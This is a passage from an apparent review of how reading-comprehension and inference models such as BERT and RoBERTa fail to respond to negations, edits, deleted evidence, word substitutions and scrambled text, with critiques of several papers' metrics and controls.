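| QuAC | workers questioning each other about an article | 33.3 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
| NewsQA | workers who had seen only a news summary | 60.1 | 54.8 | 52.3 |

The score on negated questions divided by the score on the original questions roughly measures how often the model kept its answer. This ratio is under 3% for SQuAD 2.0 and between 48% and 94% for the other datasets. Adding a filler word lowered the Natural Questions model's score more than negating the question did. The model seems to have processed "wasn't" as a minor change in wording rather than a reversal of the question's meaning.

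Sen and Saffari trace the SQuAD 2.0 model's almost perfect results on negation to its training data, in which 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. In the other four datasets, the corresponding shares are between 6% and 48%. Workers evidently often wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by adding a negation. A model could therefore learn to predict "no answer" whenever a question contains one of these words. It would pass this test, but it would also predict "no answer" for "Which country never signed the treaty?" when the passage names the country.

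Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, show that a SQuAD 2.0 model can easily be made to give "no answer" when the correct answer is still in the passage. They added a sentence to the passage that repeated most of the question but put "not" before an adjective. For example, one question was what choice is typically left independent, and the correct answer was "encoding". They added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". With such sentences added, BERT's F1 score on answerable questions fell from 84.8 to 24.2, and on 45% of the questions it switched from a correct answer to "no answer".

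This fits the formal definition of oversensitivity. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and predict from that sentence alone whether the question has an answer. If so, BERT may also have relied on one sentence when it correctly rejected some of the altered questions in the name-swap search.

Recent large language models make the same error when they answer from memory. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that these models repeat their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question is negated. For example, a model may still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

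### Edits that move the answer

Editing the passage can avoid the problem of unanswerable questions by making a different span correct, but ordinary revisions seldom do this. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tested encoder models on Wikipedia passages before and after real edits and found a relatively small drop in performance. On SQuAD 2.0, the effect seemed to depend on where the edit was relative to the question. Some copy edits caused models to answer incorrectly, while some vandalism helped them find the right answer. A test of undersensitivity needs edits that target the fact needed to answer the question.

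In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) generated such edits in invented football reports. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres, and Amanda Collins later scored from 23 metres. The answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Naomi Daniel. If Daniel "almost curled in", "couldn't curl in" or "was prevented from curling in" the goal, the answer becomes Amanda Collins. The edit adds only a few common words, and both names remain in the passage, so even a SQuAD 1.1 model can give the new answer.

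The models had never been trained on football reports of this kind, so a wrong answer might only mean that the material was unfamiliar. To check for this, Schlegel and colleagues made three versions of each report. The baseline has the original sentence, the intervention has the edited sentence, and the control leaves that sentence out. The correct answer is the same in the intervention and the control. A model that names Daniel in the baseline and Collins in the control can handle the question and identify both players. If it then wrongly names Daniel in the intervention, the edit is the likely reason for the error.

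Let B⁺, I⁺ and C⁺ be the sets of reports for which the model answers the baseline, intervention and control versions correctly. The score, called DICE, is

DICE = |B⁺ ∩ I⁺ ∩ C⁺| / |B⁺ ∩ C⁺|.

The score is the share of edited reports that the model gets right, counting only those where it also gets the other two versions right. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words and isn't too long, so an extra "from" before "26 metres" doesn't make it wrong.

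Schlegel and colleagues fine-tuned each of twelve models separately on SQuAD 1.1, NewsQA, HotpotQA and DROP, then tested them on 4,200 sets of reports. HotpotQA questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions often require counting or comparison.

| Fine-tuned on | BERT-base DICE | BERT-large DICE |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 13% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 14% |
| NewsQA, answerable questions | 13% | 14% |
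| DROP, questions with a single span as answer | 10% | 16% |

Choosing a name or number at random scores 5%, and the best of the twelve models averaged 27%. People answered correctly for 87% of a sample of 100 edited reports, with a margin of error of seven points, so the edits are clear enough for most readers, though perhaps not all.

Across all the models, 82% of wrong answers on the edited reports repeated the baseline answer. If this also holds for BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1, that model kept its baseline answer on about 0.87 × 0.82, or 71%, of the reports that count towards its score. A report has about eleven names and seven numbers on average, so random errors would rarely match the baseline answer. The edits were not chosen by searching for ones BERT would miss, so 71% is an average rate. It is higher than the 54.7% found with such a search for name swaps in SQuAD 2.0 questions,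 although the tasks and models differ.

Schlegel and colleagues found that adverbs such as "almost" were the hardest kind of edit, with an average DICE score of 14%, and explicit negation was the easiest, with 26%. Scores also fell from 23% for reports with one edited sentence to 16% for reports with three, where the model has more goals to disregard.

The reports are formulaic, and real match reports would contain more clues that a goal didn't count, such as the score. But the unusual style can't easily explain the failures, since the models had answered the other two versions correctly. The added words weren't new to the models either. Adverbs from the hardest category appear in 5% to 22% of the passages in the four training sets, but they hardly ever affect the answer there. Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions where such a word was close to the answer and found only one where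 it changed which answer was right.

### Deleting the sentence that gives the answer

In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) made a more drastic edit by removing the evidence altogether. They used HotpotQA and CoQA, which pairs each story with a series of questions. Both datasets mark the sentences each answer depends on, called the rationale. They call a model semantically faithful if its answers follow from what the text says. Such a model gives an answer that the text supports but stops giving it when an edit removes that support.

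Stories often repeat things, so deleting the rationale might leave the same information later in the text. In one CoQA story, a girl says her father has lost his job, and a friend mentions it again later. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore cut each CoQA story off after the rationale and compared the shortened story with and without the rationale. They found no such repetition in HotpotQA and used its texts uncut.

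When the deletion also removed the answer's words, the researchers put the bare answer back at the end, because a model can't select words that aren't there. For example, one story says that Alan works in an office and, in its second sentence, that he goes to a park when the day is over. With the second sentence deleted and the answer put back, the story became "Alan works in an office. park." In a second version, the language model gpt-3.5-turbo wrote a full sentence containing the answer. The correct output in both versions is "unknown". The table shows the share of questions for which the model's output exactly matched the original answer and, for the first version, how often it predicted "unknown".

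| Dataset and model | Rationale present | Rationale deleted, bare answer added | Rationale deleted, new sentence added | "Unknown" after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, BERT-base | 67.1% | 48.2% | 44.3% | 2.0% |
| CoQA, BERT-large | 72.1% | 57.8% | 46.3% | 3.8% |
| HotpotQA, BERT-base | 56.7% | 48.5% | 52.2% | 4.6% |
| HotpotQA, BERT-large | 59.6% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 5.6% |

RoBERTa and XLNet also often gave the original answer after the rationale was deleted. BERT-base predicted "unknown" for about 2% of the CoQA questions with or without the rationale. Its matches with the original answer did fall by 19 points after the deletion, but it switched to other answers rather than to "unknown".

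The added answers make the results harder to interpret. Apart from "office", "park" is the only word in Alan's shortened story that could answer a question about where he goes, so a model that must choose a place will probably choose "park". The versions with a full sentence are more natural, but a sentence written around the answer might accidentally support it.

The training data poses a larger problem, similar to the one with SQuAD 1.1. Only 1.3% of CoQA's training questions have the answer "unknown", and none of HotpotQA's do, so the models could output "unknown" but had few or no examples of when to use it. After Chaturvedi and colleagues added stories without rationales to the training data, the models predicted "unknown" for more than 90% of the test stories with the bare answer added. The results for ordinary training therefore show that the models answer without support from the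 text, but they do not show that the models are unable to detect when that support is missing.

Yes/no questions are also a weak test of whether a model detects deleted text, because a model that guessed would be right half the time. In one CoQA story, a kitten called Cotton lives above a barn, and the question is whether she lives alone. XLNet correctly answers "no", and gives the same answer without the sentence that says she wasn't alone. But the rest of the story mentions the farmer's horses sleeping in the barn, which might suggest "no" to a human reader as well.

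Deletion tests have continued with newer models because many systems now shorten long texts before a language model reads them. *SELD* (2026) compared deleting a key sentence with deleting a control sentence. In 63% to 78% of these comparisons, the model gave the same answer after either deletion as it did with the full text, but only 15% to 29% of these unchanged answers were correct. An unchanged answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model ignored evidence for a correct one.

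When the answer stayed the same after the key sentence was deleted, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions still detected the deletion in 70.3% of cases, and a detector designed for this purpose did so in 82.7%. A model's probabilities can evidently shift when evidence disappears, but not by enough to change its answer.

### Reversing what the passage says

Chaturvedi and colleagues' second test avoids the "unknown" problem by making the opposite answer correct. They took 275 yes/no questions from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA, and rewrote the rationale so that "yes" became "no" or the reverse. In one story, a man says his wife spent countless hours consoling a boy. In the edited story, she spent those hours tormenting the boy, so the answer to whether she consoled him changes from "yes" to "no".

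| Dataset and model | Original right | Edited right | Both right | Originally right answers lost after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, BERT-base | 78.2% | 58.9% | 41.5% | 47% |
| CoQA, BERT-large | 84.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% | 39% |
| HotpotQA, BERT-base | 68.6% | 39.0% | 8.8% | 87% |
| HotpotQA, BERT-large | 71.1% | 39.0% | 10.1% | 86% |

The last column is the first figure minus the third, divided by the first. For a yes/no question, it is in effect the rate at which predictions stayed the same. Accuracy on CoQA fell by only about 20 points, but BERT-base kept its answer on nearly half of the stories it had first got right. Random mistakes at its original error rate would account for 22%.

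Only 72 of the 275 CoQA edits added or removed "no" or "not", and only about 25 of those changed nothing else. The models usually switched their answers in those simple cases. They failed more often when the new text reversed the answer by describing different events, because the reader must then work out that those events rule out the original answer.

Some of these edits have disputable labels. One question asks whether a house was broken into. The original passage says that a door was apparently kicked in, while the edited one says that the door was open, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The researchers count "no" as the correct answer after the edit, but a careful reader might say that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell.

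On HotpotQA, BERT-base got exactly one version right in 90% of the pairs, which means it gave the same answer to both. Nearly all of these questions ask whether two people or things share a property, such as a nationality, and the edits change that property for one of them, for instance from American to Australian. BERT seems to have answered most of the questions without comparing the two.

Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote 130 one-sentence stories, such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house", and asked about the colour of each object. BERT-base, fine-tuned on CoQA, answered "no" to all 520 questions, including both "Was the car blue?" and "Was the car red?", and so scored 50%. BERT-large scored 95.2%, so it could usually match the colours to the objects, but its score fell to 77.3% when the researchers changed the wording to "Was there a red car?"

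*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a larger test of reversals with checked answers. Workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation, wrote questions about what the negation implied, and edited each passage in three ways. The paraphrase edit kept the meaning, the affirmative edit undid the negation, and the scope edit changed what the negation applied to. In one scope edit, a ban on the sale and transport of alcohol became a ban on sales alone. The affirmative edits changed the answers to 77.7% of the questions, and the scope edits changed the answers to 70.6%. Five other workers answered each test question, and the researchers generally kept a question only if at least four of them agreed.

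BERT-large, fine-tuned on nearly 6,000 of these questions, answered 46.3% of the test questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer, "no", would have scored 47.8%. BERT answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly for all four versions of the passage, compared with 81.6% for people. This result doesn't measure how often BERT missed the edits, because it hadn't learned to answer the original questions either. It may have failed because the questions require difficult inferences, such as whether a politician who disliked having a middle-class background would be flattered by a biography that explored it.

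The best model in the study, a text-generating model with 3 billion parameters already trained on 20 question-answering datasets, scored 73.3%. Among the questions it answered correctly for the original passage, it was also correct on 91% of the scope edits that left the answer the same, but on only 63% of those that changed it. Since the model got 9% of the edits wrong even when the answer stayed the same, the 28-point gap is a better guide to how often it missed the change than the 37% error rate.

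## What does it show when a model keeps its prediction on nonsense?

Most of the edits discussed so far leave the text readable, so a person can say what the new label should be. Other tests replace a word with anything in the model's vocabulary or scramble a whole sentence, which can produce nonsense such as "The women are doing burg". Models often give the same output after these edits, but it is hard to call this a mistake without knowing what the correct output is.

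That sentence comes from *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023), which presents the GradObstinate method. The method considers the whole vocabulary, so it can find failures that a search limited to antonyms would miss. In this example, it replaced "yoga" with "burg" in an inference hypothesis, and the model kept the same label.

### How GradObstinate picks a word and its replacement

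GradObstinate first looks for the word with the most influence on the output, using a technique called integrated gradients. It starts from a dummy input x′, in which a placeholder stands for every word, and moves gradually to the real input x. Along the way, it calculates how strongly the output f responds to each number in the words' vectors. The score of number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

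where α runs from 0 (the dummy) to 1 (the real input). A word's influence is the sum of the scores in its vector, and the word with the highest sum becomes the target.

The method then represents the target as a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary: 1 for the word itself and 0 for everything else. It adds random noise z to this list, keeping each entry of z between −1 and 1. Let L be the difference between the model's outputs with and without the noise. GradObstinate reduces L by repeating the update

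z ← z − η · sign(∂L/∂z),

where η is a fixed step size. It stops when the output matches the original one, or after 1,000 steps, and the vocabulary item with the largest entry becomes the replacement.

The gradients may contribute less than this description suggests. If the output matches after the first update, the search stops, and the replacement depends mostly on the random starting noise.

Finally, two filters are meant to remove replacements that keep the meaning. One rejects synonyms listed in WordNet. The other prompts GPT-2 to judge whether the original and edited sentences are semantically similar, and accepts the edit only if the answer is no. GPT-2 is an early text generator that was not trained to answer such questions, and the paper does not compare its answers with people's. The filters seem to miss some cases, since the ten most common replacements for "people" in the SNLI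 training set include "people" itself, perhaps as a separate vocabulary item with different spacing. Even a perfect filter of this kind would not check whether a change in meaning had also changed the correct label.

### Success in one of ten attempts

The paper tests a different encoder on each of four language tasks. One of them, ELECTRA, was pretrained to spot words that another network had swapped in. Another, DistilBERT, is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. The table gives the share of test examples (validation examples for SQuAD) on which each method found an edit that left the output unchanged.

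| Model and dataset | One word, GradObstinate | One word, antonyms | Ten words, GradObstinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, SST-2 | 97.5% | 50.1% | 93.4% |
| ALBERT, MRPC | 95.8% | 0.6% | 87.9% |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 95.1% | 24.1% | 59.3% |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 89.3% | 5.2% | 18.3% |

The one-word figures come from the paper's main table. Its appendix swaps those for SST-2 and MRPC and gives 97.7% instead of 97.5%, but the figures are so close that the swap hardly matters. The ten-word figures appear only in the appendix. Of these, 87.9% corresponds to a whole number of MRPC's 1,725 test pairs but not of SST-2's 1,821 sentences, so the appendix probably matches the ten-word figures to the right datasets.

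GradObstinate tries each example ten times, with new random noise each time, and needs only one success, as in the earlier searches. If a two-label model labelled each edited text at random, with equal odds, the chance that at least one of ten edits kept the original label would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. That is higher than GradObstinate's success rates on SST-2 and MRPC, even though such a model would change its prediction on about half the edits.

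Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, describe three ways an inference model might treat a meaningless sentence pair. It could always answer "neutral", pick one of the three labels at random, or ignore the damage and keep the label it gave the original pair. The table shows how often a model behaving in each way would keep its original label, assuming its original answers were split equally among the three labels.

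| Treatment of nonsense | Average edit | At least one of ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 33% | 33% |
| Random label | 33% | 98% |
| Original label | 100% | 100% |

We therefore can't tell from a rate of 95% on SNLI whether DistilBERT ignores the replaced word or responds to it erratically. Sinha and colleagues report both kinds of figure for RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI. They shuffled the words of each pair in 100 ways, leaving no word in its original position. For 98.7% of pairs, the model gave at least one shuffled version the correct label. But when it had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave that label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions.

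An unchanged answer is less likely to be a coincidence on SQuAD, because there are many possible answers. When GradObstinate replaced "sculpted" with "volunteered" in a question about who sculpted Chopin's tombstone, RoBERTa still answered "Clésinger", evidently because of the rest of the question. When the method replaced ten words, which is most or all of a typical question, it found an edit that kept the answer for only 18.3% of questions. RoBERTa's answers do seem to depend on the question, although replacing one word often leaves them unchanged.

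### Does the correct label change?

If two sentences are not equivalent, they will normally still not be equivalent after one of them becomes gibberish. One of the paper's examples replaces the words of "Total Information Awareness is now Terrorism Information Awareness" with a string that includes "summonhanna", "finalized" and "riley". ALBERT keeps the label "not equivalent", which is surely right. In another example, a sentence about a jump in the shares of the phone company Orange becomes a similar string, and ALBERT surely makes a mistake by keeping the label "equivalent". GradObstinate's success rate counts both examples as successes.

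In inference, "neutral" can likewise be the correct label for nonsense, as *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* acknowledges, because a meaningless hypothesis has no connection to the premise. About a third of SNLI pairs are neutral. If DistilBERT rightly kept that label for all of them in the ten-word test, its overall rate of 59.3% means that it wrongly kept the label for about 39% of the other pairs. In one example, a string including "devices" and "groundwork" replaces "Four girls are swimming", and the model still predicts that it follows from a premise about girls playing in water. The same calculation for MRPC, where 68% of pairs are equivalent, gives a rate of about 82% for the equivalent pairs.

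Sentiment classification has no neutral label for nonsense, but replacing one word often doesn't change the text's overall sentiment. In one SST-2 example, GradObstinate replaces "mess" with "dixon" in a review of *Gangs of New York*. The review still says that the film's "only saving grace" is that it ends by blowing nearly everything up, so "negative" is still the best label.

We would need human labels to know how many of the successes are like this, and the paper doesn't provide any. Feng and colleagues did collect some in their experiment with deleted words, which used models older than BERT. They gave crowd workers SNLI pairs whose hypotheses had been cut to one or two words without changing the model's prediction. The workers' accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% on entailments and from 76.2% to 60.6% on contradictions, but only from 55.4% to 52.7% on neutral pairs. So people, too, often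 give a damaged neutral pair its old label, and an unchanged prediction on such a pair is weak evidence of a fault.

As a control, Feng and colleagues also deleted words at random until the text was as short as their method's version, then asked people which of the two better matched the original. For SNLI, people chose the method's version 42% to 51% of the time, depending on the label, so its choice of words looked almost random to them. GradObstinate needs a similar control that replaces the target word at random, with the same ten attempts. Without it, we can't tell whether the search found special weaknesses or whether most replacements would have worked.

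### Replacements reused on other texts and models

The paper's transfer tests come closer to such a control. They take a replacement found in one example and apply it to every example containing the target word, including examples from other datasets with other models. Each example gets only one edit, so the table shows the average rate at which each model kept its output.

| Replacement | ALBERT, MRPC | DistilBERT, SNLI | RoBERTa, SQuAD |
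|---|---|---|---|
| "yoga" → "burg" | no examples | 70% of 231 | 91% of 11 |
| "people" → "async" | 100% of 163 | 96% of 47,947 | 100% of 1,759 |
| "is" → "Distance" | 100% of 2,534 | 95% of 263,000 | 40% of 35,280 |
| "not" → "settlements" | 100% of 492 | 55% of 8,410 | 6% of 2,666 |
| full stop → "charged" | 100% of 5,792 | 95% of 455,983 | 86% of 1,545 |

The paper takes such results to mean that the replacements work across contexts and models, and it tests some on GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the rates for RoBERTa vary from 6% to 100%, and several of the high rates are unsurprising. For example, replacing "is" with "Distance" in "A man is surfing" makes the sentence ungrammatical but still clear, so the label should stay the same. The program also seems to have replaced letters inside longer words. Its replacement for "or" affected 35,235 SQuAD questions, over a third of the total, which makes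 sense only if it also changed words such as "for".

ALBERT's results are strange because it kept its output in every case, across about 60 replacements and thousands of pairs. A model that gave all pairs the same label would produce this result. The paper's examples include pairs with both labels, which counts against that explanation, but the paper doesn't report ALBERT's accuracy on MRPC, which could help test it. The paper instead attributes the result to MRPC being a simple task that doesn't require a deep understanding of sentences.

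### Why did antonyms almost never work on MRPC?

GradObstinate's paper reports that replacing a word with an antonym left ALBERT's output unchanged for only 0.58% of MRPC test pairs. Chen and colleagues report 67.8% for BERT on the same dataset. If both figures measured the same thing, ALBERT would almost never make an error that BERT makes on most pairs.

The difference between the models is probably not the explanation, because ALBERT kept its output after every replacement in the transfer tests, even when "not" became "settlements". The same model would be unlikely to react to nearly every antonym.

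The choice of target word is a better explanation. The antonym test in the GradObstinate paper attacks the word that integrated gradients rank highest. Across the three sentence-pair tasks, most of these targets are punctuation marks, pronouns, adverbs and determiners such as "the". Frequent targets in MRPC include "said", "for", "that", "he" and "percent", none of which has an obvious antonym. The search by Chen and colleagues can try another word when the first has no usable antonym.

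The two rates also have different denominators. Chen and colleagues leave out pairs that the model initially got wrong and, presumably, pairs that are not equivalent. GradObstinate's formula divides by all examples, and 0.58% corresponds to ten of the 1,725 test pairs. This difference explains only part of the gap. If about 60% of pairs were both equivalent and correctly labelled, dividing by all pairs would lower Chen and colleagues' rate from 68% to about 41%.

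So the 0.58% probably reflects how rarely the target word had an antonym, and is weak evidence of how ALBERT responds to antonyms. The other datasets fit this explanation. The antonym rate was 24.1% on SNLI, where common targets include "man", "woman" and "boy", and 50.1% on SST-2, where many influential words are presumably adjectives such as "remarkable". The SST-2 figure might have been the paper's most useful result if people had checked the labels, since a sentence is usually still readable after a word is replaced with its antonym.

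A fair comparison of GradObstinate with an antonym list would use only examples whose target word has an antonym, and give both methods the same number of attempts. GradObstinate's reported 95-point advantage on MRPC mainly reflects its ability to replace commas, which have no antonyms.

### Word salad

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, damaged texts much more heavily, and without searching for edits that would keep the prediction. Their nine "destructive transformations" are meant to leave an input with no correct label. Some shuffle, reverse or alphabetise the words. Others rank the words or word fragments by their influence on the model, then delete the least influential half or replace it with random vocabulary items or copies of an influential word or fragment. For tasks with two texts, they damaged only one.

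To check that the transformed sentences were meaningless, crowd workers judged 900 of them and 900 ordinary sentences, with three workers per sentence. The majority called 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible, compared with 91% of those with random replacements and 8% of the ordinary ones.

The main tests used RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned separately on five datasets. "Agreement" is the share of examples where the model gave the damaged input the same label as the original.

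| | MNLI | SNLI | QQP | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, words shuffled | 79.4% | 81.1% | 88.4% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Agreement, half replaced at random | 63.0% | 51.9% | 69.9% | 56.6% | 78.1% |
| Agreement, half replaced by repetition | 49.7% | 68.5% | 77.1% | 68.1% | 81.3% |
| Average confidence, original inputs | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Average confidence, damaged inputs | 94.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

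GradObstinate lacks a control, but the second row partly substitutes for one. With one attempt per sentence, RoBERTa kept 78% of its predictions on SST-2 after random items replaced half of the text. A search that changes only one word and has ten attempts should therefore succeed very often, however it chooses the replacement. The comparison isn't exact, because Gupta and colleagues replaced the least influential words, while GradObstinate replaces the most influential one.

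Gupta and colleagues measure how often a model's predictions on damaged inputs agree with its original ones, and compare this with random guessing, which would give 33% for inference and 50% for the other tasks. This baseline is too low for the paraphrase datasets. A model that called every damaged pair "not duplicates" would agree with about 63% of its original predictions on QQP, because most QQP pairs are not duplicates. Agreement after random replacement was only slightly higher, at 69.9%. Some of that agreement may come from correct answers, since a question and a string of random words are not duplicates.

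Two of the transformations avoid this problem because the wrong answer is always the same. One replaces all of one text with the most influential token from the other. For example, one QQP pair becomes "How do I post a question in quora?" and "ora". RoBERTa classified 98.9% of such pairs as duplicates on QQP and 100% as equivalent on MRPC. It also predicted entailment for 80.4% of the MNLI pairs.

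The paraphrase results are better evidence of a fault than the agreement scores, because the paraphrase inputs have a correct label. "Ora" is not a paraphrase of a question about how to post a question. The model apparently treats a lack of unmatched words as a sign that two texts are equivalent, even when one leaves out nearly everything in the other.

### What should a classifier do if it has no "meaningless" option?

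Gupta and colleagues argue that the labels don't apply to word salad. They reject calling a scrambled hypothesis neutral, because a neutral hypothesis is a sentence unrelated to the premise and a scrambled hypothesis isn't a sentence. They conclude that a reliable model should choose at random among its N labels, giving each a probability near 1/N. Sinha and colleagues similarly say that entailment is undefined for scrambled sentences, which are neither true nor false.

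*When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) defends keeping the label on the grounds that word order often repeats information the words already carry. Readers can work out who is chasing what from a scrambled version of "The cat is chasing two balls", because balls don't chase cats, but they can't work out who beats whom from a scrambled version of "Sam beats John".

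To measure the difference, they trained a language model called T5 to restore the order of scrambled Wikipedia sentences. For an original sentence s and a scrambled version t, they calculated

pmi(s; t) = log₂ [q(s | t) / p(s)],

where q(s | t) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the original given the scrambled words, and p(s) is the probability of the original without that help. A high value means that the words go a long way towards determining their order. The model restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock" but only 50.6% of those like "Sam beats John", about what one would expect from guessing which person is the subject.

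They then scrambled inputs that RoBERTa had classified correctly. Across seven tasks, RoBERTa kept its prediction more often when their original order was easier to recover, although the estimated effect of 1.87 has a 95% interval that just includes zero (−0.09 to 3.67). The relationship was steep for BoolQ's yes/no questions and nearly flat for SST-2 and MRPC.

The flat results on SST-2 and MRPC need another explanation, since RoBERTa kept its predictions even when the original word order was hard to recover. For SST-2, the obvious explanation is that the label rarely depends on word order. A list containing "tedious", "waste" and "awful" probably came from a negative review, whatever order the words are in. The MRPC result is less reassuring, because swapping two names in a sentence can stop it from being a paraphrase of the other.

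*Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) shows that word meanings usually reveal which noun is the subject. A model could therefore do well on scrambled text overall, but it should still fail when the meaning depends on word order. In the paper's English sample, only about 10% of sentences have both an animate subject and an animate object, as in "Sam beats John", so a model can ignore word order in them without losing much accuracy overall. This fits BERT's failure on the rearranged Quora questions in PAWS.

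Human performance doesn't settle the dispute. When Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to label damaged inputs as well as they could, accuracy fell to near chance, from 77% to 35% on MNLI and from 83% to 49% on SST-2. But the words may still indicate the label even when people can't find it. RoBERTa fine-tuned only on shuffled SST-2 sentences scored 92.0% on normal ones, compared with 94.0% after normal training. The workers may also have made little effort, or found the other transformations harder than shuffling.

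Sinha and colleagues gave two specialists in inference 200 shuffled MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. One specialist got 58% right and the other 38%, where guessing would give about 33%. The shuffled texts therefore kept some meaning for at least one reader.

On either view, the right response depends on the kind of damage. Keeping "negative" for a shuffled bad review is reasonable, because choosing a label at random would throw away useful information. Calling a question and "ora" duplicates is wrong on both views. When a pair could have any label, a classifier without a "meaningless" option can still assign similar probabilities to the labels it has, but RoBERTa's average confidence of over 92% on damaged inputs shows that it rarely does so.

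### Training a model to reject nonsense

Making a model's confidence match its accuracy doesn't solve this. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods for doing so. All three worked on ordinary MNLI examples, but the model still gave reordered texts the same label as the originals 80% to 82% of the time.

They then tried three ways of getting the model to recognise damaged inputs:

- With a confidence threshold, the system rejects any input whose highest probability is too low. This caught only 29% to 58% of damaged inputs, because confidence on them was nearly as high as on normal ones.
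- Entropy training adds damaged examples to the training data and rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly over the labels. Combined with a threshold, it caught 89% to 99%.
- An extra class gives the model an "invalid" label and damaged examples of it. This caught 95% to 99.8%, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by at most 1.9 points.

The model achieved these high rates on kinds of damage it had seen in training. A model trained to reject only shuffled text caught 99.9% of reversed texts, but only 49% of those with random replacements and 33% of those with deletions. It had learned to recognise a type of damage rather than meaninglessness in general.

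Sinha and colleagues used entropy training, which teaches a model to give the three labels nearly equal probabilities on shuffled MNLI pairs. The share of pairs for which at least one of 100 shuffled versions got the correct label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal pairs. We would expect about this rate if the model now gave nearly all shuffled pairs the same label. When the probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny preference for one label is enough to decide the prediction every time, so the low rate doesn't mean that the model understands the sentences.

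Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, developed the extra class further. They shuffled inputs by single words, pairs of words or groups of three, labelled the results "invalid", and trained on equal numbers of valid and invalid examples. On question answering, inference and grammar tasks, their BERT-based models identified over 92% of shuffled inputs as invalid and wrongly rejected 0.1% to 2.3% of normal ones.

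The method worked less well on SWAG, a task in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short text. Shuffling the opening sentence still had little effect on the model's choices. A model could pick the right ending for 60% of examples without that sentence, so it had little need to use the order of its words.

A model that has learned to reject shuffled text can still fail on readable sentences in which word order changes the answer. Al-Negheimish and colleagues' MNLI model flagged at least 94% of shuffled MNLI pairs as invalid. They also tested it on inference pairs whose hypotheses reuse words from the premise. For example, "The lawyer who met the judge resigned" contains the words "the judge resigned", but it doesn't follow that the judge resigned. On pairs like this, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, BERT's accuracy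 rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. When the hypothesis was a complete clause of the premise, as in "If the judge resigned, the lawyer slept", accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 11.5%.

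## Why do these models ignore words that matter?

BERT fine-tuned for inference tends to predict that "the judge resigned" follows from "The lawyer who met the judge resigned". Pretraining may have given it vectors that don't record who resigned. Or the vectors may record this, but fine-tuning may not have taught the model to use that information for inference. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) calls the first explanation the "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis" and the second the "Missed Connection Hypothesis". Fixing the error should take only a few well-chosen training examples if the second is right, but probably far more if the first is.

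Researchers have also proposed more specific causes in the training data, the training loss, the pretrained vectors and the use of word order. Much of the evidence is correlational, such as the finding that failures are more common with certain kinds of words. A stronger test is to change only the suspected cause and check whether the failure becomes rarer.

### Word overlap in inference

In MNLI, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise usually follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models learn this pattern as a rule, along with two narrower versions of it. The table gives each rule, a pair on which it fails, and the number of MNLI training pairs that fit or contradict it. Each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

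| The hypothesis follows if it… | Pair on which the rule fails | Fit | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

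A model that followed the first rule would be right about 89% of the pairs it covers. The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the training data, so getting them all wrong would hardly affect accuracy. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and handle these pairs with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation.

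McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to find out whether models follow these rules. It has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 30 templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. The sentences describe events that would be just as plausible with the roles swapped, such as a judge calling a lawyer, so a model can't pass by rejecting implausible hypotheses.

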